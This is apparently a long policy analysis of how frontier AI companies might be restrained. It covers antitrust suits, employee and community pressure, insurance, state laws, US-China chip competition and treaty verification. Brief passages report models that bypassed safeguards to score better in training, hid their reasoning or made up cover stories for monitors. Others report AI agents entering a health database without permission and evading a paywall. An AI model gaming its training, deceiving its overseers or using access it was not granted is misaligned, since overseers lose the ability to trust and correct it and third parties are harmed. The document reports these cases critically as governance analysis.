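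The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

The case is at an early stage, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove that an agreement existed or to win the right to represent other subscribers. Public statements can count against a company. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused the advertising firm Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. But the leaders' September posts contained no date, quota or other limit that anyone could have agreed to. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show harm, since the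 companies kept releasing better models that autumn. Amodei's later delays look like one company's decision, which the plaintiffs say they accept.

Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage companies from cooperating, because it is expensive to defend against and a company that loses pays three times the damage. Fear of similar claims helped break up the banks' climate alliance before any court had ruled against it.

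The plaintiffs draw a distinction that is familiar in law but awkward in practice. They would allow each company to restrain itself alone, when it stands to lose the most to competitors, but forbid the companies from exchanging promises that could reduce that loss enough to make restraint viable.

### Three ways to make it legal

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2020 it cleared drug makers to share information about manufacturing Covid antibody treatments. Such a letter suits discussions about testing or security. It offers much less protection for an agreement to slow down, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its mind. The White House accord offers no better protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld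 the convictions of oil companies for propping up petrol prices, even though federal officials had known about their scheme.

Amodei asked in his first essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver that blocked private lawsuits would need authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence if they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for AI, officials would have to decide that AI posed the right kind of threat to national defence, and the administration has shown little interest in slowing anyone down.

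Congress could instead pass an exemption written for AI. It might cover only named subjects, require officials to attend meetings, and expire after a few years. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history, because they could collude and stifle competition. The carmakers' case shows that this worry is reasonable. An exemption would let companies cooperate, but they would still need a reason to keep their promises, unless the law also let them sign contracts that a court would enforce.

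Government rules avoid the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has also protected companies that lobby together for regulation, even when the regulation would benefit them. A law could bind companies that refused to join any agreement, and give inspectors the power to punish. One objection is the risk of regulatory capture, which Sacks warned about. Legislation would also take time, and President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". The law would not reach foreign developers unless their own governments adopted something similar.

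Each company can admit evaluators on its own, so none needs a legal exemption. The law matters for the next step, when companies set a shared limit.

### Are AI companies hostages of one another?

The events of 2026 suggest that rival companies can police one another, up to a point. OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic, Google and xAI also had to answer for it. NPR notes that Altman promised evaluators access after details of the attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had offered the same. Members of Congress responded with proposals aimed at the most advanced models in general, so a ban would have hurt a company with a spotless record as much as OpenAI.

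If AI escaped human control, the companies would suffer along with everyone else, so they have a stronger shared interest in preventing disaster than any nuclear operator had. That interest restrains a company only if its leaders believe the danger is real and that their own next model adds to it. A leader who thinks a rival will build the dangerous system anyway has much less reason to hold back.

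Commercial incentives discourage AI companies from policing one another as nuclear operators did. AI companies sell similar services to the same customers, so one firm can gain business from another's scandal, whereas nobody in Ohio could switch to a Pennsylvania utility after an accident. Nuclear operators shared their lessons freely, but Anthropic withholds evidence from evaluators' reports because it might help competitors. No regulator in the United States yet has the power to shut down a frontier model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom. AI incidents so far, such as the Hugging Face attack, have also done little damage, whereas the Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor and cost about $1 billion to clean up.

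The companies therefore resemble the chemical makers more than the nuclear operators. They share an interest in avoiding accidents that make headlines, so one might expect them to cooperate on security and incident reporting. They have far less reason to police a gradual loss of caution, such as shortening a safety test or letting staff use a model before checks are complete.

Governments could give companies a stronger reason to police one another by making them share liability. The Price-Anderson Act made every reactor owner help pay for an accident at any plant, regardless of who was to blame. Applied to AI, pooled liability would give each developer a direct financial interest in its rivals' safety. It would also make careful companies pay for careless ones, and a company with little money could take risks at the others' expense. Amodei says in his November essay that courts should apportion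 responsibility by fault, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval. This approach is fairer to careful companies but gives them less reason to watch the others.

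## Pressure on AI companies from workers, courts, towns and investors

Rival AI companies have only weak reasons to police one another, so restraint may depend on people who control something the companies need, such as skilled labour, land or money. By late 2026 many of these people were frightened or angry, and some were using that control, while others were paying the companies to go faster.

### Employees who doubt their own models

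The most successful use of workers' power at an AI company did not restrain the technology. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. The board reinstated him within five days because it could not have replaced so many researchers. Many of the employees also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares.

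Individual resignations have achieved less. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team. That month the news site Vox reported that departing staff risked losing their shares if they refused to promise never to criticise the company, and OpenAI then released former staff from those promises. Employees could speak more freely, but OpenAI's research went on as before.

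Drawing on more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that bypassed safeguards to score better in training, and others that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

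The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees "many" refers to. The July staff statement is better evidence of how many were concerned because people signed it by name, but the signers asked only for the means to slow down. In reply to Mills, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases and Anthropic pointed to its postponed training run, but neither company credited its staff's objections.

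Some insiders favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but it would not help if a model deceived its developers. It would also leave outsiders with even less to test. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Workers may also have less power later. Cihon and colleagues expected employees' influence to fade once their skills became easier to replace, and AI that does research replaces those skills. A refusal to train the next model would probably harm a company more today than in two years.

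### Lawsuits over harm that has not happened yet

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against unlawful business practices, but not damages.

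Such plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

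- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers public health or interferes with the use of property. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that got into an Australian government health database without permission and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. On the larger dangers, the plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

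Courts are more used to suits over past injury. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions, giving them dangerous medical advice and helping some to plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in similar litigation against Meta in 2023. A judge can examine what ChatGPT told a particular teenager, but granting what the nonprofits want would require deciding how likely a future disaster is and which new models are advanced enough to forbid.

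The two kinds of suit overlap, because some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, went further in September by asking a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

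OpenAI responded to Florida that safety policies should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The answer is self-interested, but collective action theory supports it, since an order against OpenAI alone would lead its customers to switch to rivals. An order against all five defendants in the nonprofits' case would not give any of them an advantage over the others, but it is much harder to win.

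The plaintiffs have easier access to evidence than the smokers who sued tobacco companies before the leaks of 1994, because they can quote essays, interviews and posts. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Florida also used OpenAI's own safety warnings in its motion. A company that expects its warnings to be used against it in court has a reason to issue fewer of them, which would make it harder for rivals to learn that they share a concern.

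Lawsuits have so far changed products more than they have changed the pace of research. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, which introduced parental controls the following month. By contrast, OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models the week before Florida filed its motion, so by that account the motion cannot have caused the pause. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case by 13 November.

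### Insurers that would rather not cover the risk

Insurers can restrain a company by charging more for dangerous conduct, as the nuclear operators' insurer did. With AI, they have so far mostly tried to limit their own exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that W. R. Berkley, Great American and AIG had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to exclude them yet.

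Some insurers do cover narrower risks. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from chatbots that perform worse than expected. This may encourage businesses to choose reliable tools, but it has little effect on whether a developer trains a more powerful model.

Catastrophic risk is harder to insure. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic warned in its November share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most $500 billion, so neither they nor their insurers have a financial reason to consider the other $4.5 trillion.

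A law could use this gap to restrain AI companies by forbidding them to train frontier models without enough insurance. If nobody would sell them the insurance, they would have to stop training those models. Congress faced the same difficulty with nuclear power and chose to keep the industry going by capping reactor owners' liability in the Price-Anderson Act.

### Towns that refuse data centres

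Local governments control the land on which companies build data centres. They adopted 173 moratoria on new data centres in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to figures from the researcher Michael Bommarito in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026). By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or ban, by the higher count in Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in the November midterms.

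Wilson's reasoning about regulation helps explain why opposition to data centres grew so quickly. The dangers of AI are spread across everyone, but a data centre's noise, water use and electricity demand affect identifiable neighbours, who can all attend the same council meeting. By early 2026 there were 833 opposition groups in 49 states (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*).

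Trackers disagree about how much these groups have stopped, partly because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, combines blocked and delayed projects, whereas the research firm Relae counts projects that community opposition ended. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives Relae's for the third:

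| Period in 2026 | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae had counted seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the year's cancellations much higher than earlier estimates. These sums may overstate the lost capacity, because developers often seek permission in several places before building in one.

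The losses are small compared with the industry's plans. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that American data centres could add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and construction of nearly half of that is already well advanced. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a lower forecast of 38 gigawatts for that year and estimates that the bans have delayed 2.3 gigawatts, which is about 6% of that forecast.

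The numbers of bans and delayed projects differ so much partly because many towns act before any developer arrives. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments using temporary restrictions to gain time to write rules on land, water and electricity. A moratorium in a county where nobody planned to build deprives AI companies only of a possible future site.

Measures that cover a whole state are harder to avoid. New York's pause on environmental permits for large facilities has delayed nearly one gigawatt, and an audit that Texas's governor ordered has added months to the wait for a grid connection. In New Mexico, local opposition and problems with permits and power delayed the $165 billion Project Jupiter enough that the software company Oracle took steps to protect itself from the costs.

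Local bans resemble the early smoking bans in that a town keeps the benefit of refusing whatever its neighbours do, so it has no reason to free-ride. Unlike smoking bans, though, they can push the problem elsewhere, because a company that loses one site can look for another, much as CFC production could have moved to countries outside the ozone treaty.

Most towns are not trying to restrain AI. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reports that communities paused projects to reconsider their policies and negotiate benefits. A developer could meet many of their objections by building its own power plant, using less water and paying more tax, without training fewer models. Even if opposition caused a national shortage of computing power, companies could prioritise training over serving customers. Opposition to data centres has therefore mostly raised costs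 and moved projects to other sites, with some delay where states have joined in.

### How much voters care

Americans are worried about AI, but that doesn't mean they vote on it. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives a more recent figure of 59% who oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

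A person can favour restraint on all these questions and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Ballot measures on data centres show what voters want on that subject alone, but they are weaker evidence of how many would abandon a party over it. After the midterms, The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that data centres had a mixed effect on voting in rural counties.

Politicians may respond to the worry anyway, because they don't know how strong it is. Berkowitz reports that by September, legislators believed they could win support by cracking down on AI. That belief can influence a vote in Congress even if few citizens would have changed their own votes over the issue.

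### Investors and customers who want growth

Investors could make restraint a condition of funding, but AI companies' finances create pressure against it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November. In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

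Commitments on this scale make a long pause expensive. Anthropic would still owe much of the money for data centres during a pause, and investors who bought shares in November expected growth. Anthropic has one main business, like the cigarette companies of the 1950s and unlike DuPont.

OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it does not yet face the pressure of a daily share price and quarterly public reports, but it still has to persuade private investors to pay for its computing.

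OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Directors can therefore choose to slow down, but this legal form doesn't give the public a right to make them do so, since only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance.

A pension fund that owns shares in every large company has reason to want AI companies to be more cautious, because an AI disaster could damage all its other holdings. But it owns only a small part of each AI company and would share the benefits of any campaign with every other investor, so it is tempted to free-ride. Customers mostly reward better and cheaper models. Huamani reports that four customers have sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

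### A statement aimed at one company

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

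People with such different aims could sign because they shared a complaint. An accelerationist may think Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get favourable rules, while a safety researcher may think the company ignores its own warnings. The Future of Life Institute's more specific statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed it.

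The November statement did not noticeably hurt the share sale, which set a record. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in releases and its delay in training, but he described the training delay as voluntary, and the company may have planned both steps earlier. Such criticism can hold a company to its promises, but it can also teach rivals that promising more attracts more blame, as the banks learned in their climate alliance.

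### State laws, federal threats and election money

California has gone furthest towards binding the companies. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and independent audits and made developers liable for harm. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

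Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, describes SB 53 as a compromise between people who fear catastrophe, people who worry more about present harms, and people who want rapid development. Anthropic endorsed it, but other large companies opposed it. The law requires developers to publish their plans and report their accidents, which makes their conduct more visible, but each company still decides whether to hold back and how fast to train.

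Federal politicians have tried to stop states from going further. In 2025 a draft of President Trump's main budget bill would have prevented states from regulating AI for a decade, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the companies still have an incentive to seek a weaker national standard from Congress.

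Senator Bernie Sanders instead wants a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Congress had passed no general AI regulation by the time Democrats won control in November, though Swenson thinks this may change. A ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump has opposed even a slowdown.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman and Altman later wrote an essay calling for shared limits on AI, which shows that a donor can fund opposition to regulation and soon afterwards ask for some of it. Small firms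 with everything at stake do not always want the same law, but they can all afford to lobby, unlike most of the scattered public they might endanger.

### One target, different demands

These groups put pressure on the same few companies, but most of them could get what they want without slower AI:

| Group | Main demand | What might satisfy it without slower AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worried employees | Models that developers can control | Little, unless researchers solve the technical problem quickly |
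| Nonprofits suing five companies | A halt to more advanced models | Almost nothing |
| States suing OpenAI | Penalties and a safer ChatGPT | Payments, warnings and protection for children |
| Towns | No data centre, or better terms | A different site, or a developer that supplies its own power |
| Subscribers suing over a slowdown | No agreement between rivals | Continued competition |

The groups have worked together best when they only needed to block something. Tran credits an "unlikely coalition" with defeating the proposed ban on state AI laws, which safety advocates, progressive Democrats and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon opposed. They did not have to agree on how states should regulate AI. A parents' group could defend chatbot laws while a safety group defended SB 53.

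To restrain AI companies, more of these groups need a demand they can each support for their own reasons. One candidate is a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes safety rules. Towns would no longer have to fight each project separately, and safety campaigners would get a limit on computing power whose violations inspectors could see from the road. Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, as did several leading House Democrats after the 2026 midterms, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach a vote.

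Such a moratorium would take jobs from construction workers and tax revenue from some counties, so its supporters would have to compensate them or expect their opposition. It would also work slowly. If Congress stopped only new projects, the companies could still finish almost 25 gigawatts of data center capacity already at an advanced stage of construction for 2027, and train their next models there.

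## Restraint across borders: the United States, China and open models

A moratorium from Congress would not bind anyone in China. Critics of a slowdown, including President Trump, therefore argue that if only the United States slowed down, China would take the lead in AI. For this to happen, Chinese developers would have to be close behind and have enough computing power to overtake, and American companies would have to slow down by more than their lead. For this to be a good reason not to slow down, a Chinese lead would also have to be worse than the danger the slowdown was meant to reduce.

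### Months behind, with far fewer chips

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap may grow to nine months. Parekh says the gap was three to six months until recently, and that China kept it that small through smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three. These estimates rest mostly on released models, so they may miss part of American companies' lead in unreleased ones.

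The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI. They identified cooling units in satellite pictures and used the amount of heat those units could remove to infer how much power the computers could use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the working buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

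Huawei is also far behind as a manufacturer. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), it will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it catch up. Plentiful power lets a country run less efficient chips but does not make up for a shortage of them.

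Comparisons of domestic hardware understate the computing power available to Chinese companies. They rent foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. They can also train models on Chinese chips if they accept higher costs, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

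A developer with few chips can stay close behind the leaders by copying methods that others have already tested. Pulling ahead would be harder because it would have to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail. China's chip shortage is therefore better evidence that it would struggle to build a long lead than that it would fail to catch up.

### What open-weight models change

Chinese companies release the trained parameters, or weights, of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open-weight models trail the frontier by at least as much as China does. Estimates of this lag vary with the tests and the period. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by only about three months on average.

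A developer that sells access to a model can monitor its users, add safeguards later or withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and users can train the safeguards out of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

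An American slowdown would delay new capabilities, but open-weight models would still catch up with what American companies had already achieved. If they lag by seven months, governments and software companies have about that long to prepare for people using a new capability without restrictions. American and European companies also publish weights, so a treaty with China would not by itself stop capabilities from spreading through open models.

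### How much slowing the lead allows

Suppose that American companies are seven months ahead and that Chinese progress continues at a constant rate. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up after seven months. If they work at half speed, it takes 14 months, and at three-quarters speed, 28. In each case, the Americans have delayed their own progress by seven months by the time China catches up. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the same delay over a longer period.

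Amodei wants an extra year or two but puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed speed limit to delay fully automated research by about two months, which fits within that lead, but a two-year delay would exceed it unless China slowed down as well.

Amodei would therefore try to slow China. In his September essay, he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to block chip smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He and Mowshowitz both support three bills on the subject. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Anthropic has argued that such measures could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a close race.

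On 6 December, six days after his second essay, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that both should join a verifiable global pause if it included China. He called the chances of such a pause "very low", especially of one that lasted long, but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Anthropic gives up little by making this offer as long as he expects China to refuse.

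He thought a global slowdown from several causes was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while chip controls, better security and limits on distillation held China back. The Chinese government would also restrain its developers somewhat because AI threatens its political control. The two sides could negotiate limited measures, such as hotlines and bans on the worst military uses.

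Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland goes further and proposes an immediate pause. Others reject any slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) supports the position in Trump's posts about winning the race.

Much of this dispute concerns how much a lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model would not obviously bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Being first to build an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors would help the United States only if it kept control of the AI, and Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that it would.

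### How China has responded

According to the state-run Global Times, China's commerce ministry said Amodei's September essay was more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

The Chinese experts the Global Times interviewed made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but openly tries to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both points are accurate, and they explain why a Chinese official might see the safety argument as commercial or strategic. But the newspaper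 chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers generally think.

Other Chinese statements are more favourable to joint restraint. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A government-backed safety framework published that September listed loss of human control among the risks. None of these commits China to developing AI more slowly, but they show that the danger is an accepted topic of discussion there.

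### A hotline and a draft export list

During the Chinese state visit of September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It does not limit what either side builds, and each government still decides what to report.

China's draft export controls of 16 October also would not limit the pace of development. They cover 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, and they would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through websites or apps. The government could use such a list to keep a dangerous model in the country, but the current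 draft would leave most open-weight releases unrestricted.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that binding cooperation on many aspects of AI is currently close to impossible. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but it cannot override powerful members and lacks the technical staff to keep up.

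They think a crisis could change this, as Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety. But they also warn that a crisis may not produce cooperation, citing the disjointed response to Covid. The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of their argument. The hotline followed within months, without a limit on development.

### What a treaty would have to check

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and builds on a draft agreement that colleagues published in 2025. States would ban training runs that used more than a set amount of computing. They would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory so that only those centres received them. They would also restrict research that made powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models.

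Each state would need proof that its rivals were complying. Devices on the chips might distinguish training new models from running existing ones, though current versions are mostly prototypes. If states didn't trust these devices, inspectors could verify that a rival's chips were switched off, but the rival would then also lose the income from its existing models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

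Inspectors who measured only computing power would not have to see a model's weights, so they would need less than the access China refuses to give. Outsiders can already measure computing power roughly without any access. Cottier and Bye, for example, estimated Horinger's to within a factor of about two.

### Chips as leverage

Frontier AI developers depend on very few companies for their chips. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of civilian equipment that could help build nuclear weapons has 6 to 59 manufacturers (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

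Belfield proposes using this concentration to draw countries into an agreement. An international agency would certify countries that regulated frontier AI properly, and only those countries could import the best chips. Like the ozone treaty's trade rules, this would penalize countries that stayed out. It would also take effect before a country could build anything dangerous, because developers cannot start without chips.

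Belfield and Amodei both treat chips as leverage, but Belfield offers them in return for joining a treaty, while Amodei would deny them to China for now. A country that expects to be refused chips whatever it does has no reason to join to get them, and a strong reason to make its own. The controls may gain time but weaken China's incentive to join, unless Washington says what China would have to do to get them lifted. Selling chips without conditions would also waste the leverage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

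Several developments could weaken control over chips even if China joined. Barnett rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Development | Effect on a treaty | Possible response | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips spread | Secret training becomes possible | Location checks; sales through cloud services | Difficult |
| Developers can train across many small sites | No single site looks suspicious | Lower limits on unmonitored chips | Difficult |
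| Training becomes more efficient | A dangerous model fits under the cap | Lower the cap; restrict research | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Monitor the use of models as well | Almost impossible |
| States refuse inspection | Rivals cannot trust one another | Satellites, power data, supply records | Possible |

The main effect of efficiency gains is to limit how long a treaty could last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. The 2025 draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100-class chips unmonitored. If a model now takes 100,000 such chips to train, efficiency would have to improve 6,250-fold before 16 could do it in the same time. A treaty without research limits might therefore remain effective for about eight years at the slow rate, but only about two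 at the fast one.

Barnett's plan also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave in use. That assumption is becoming doubtful, because METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If such models can speed up the search for better training methods, limits on human researchers will achieve less.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. But Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that this uncertainty makes people less willing to sacrifice. The uncertainty is therefore a better argument for preparations that require little sacrifice, such as registering chips, than for expecting governments to accept a halt that requires a lot.

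### How an agreement would end

States may refuse to sign an agreement if they see no way out of it. Finke examined eight treaties or pairs of treaties on arms and the environment and found that none specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Most dealt only with individual members leaving.

Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this on a case in which an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond. But four months' notice may give the others little protection if a member can prepare in secret.

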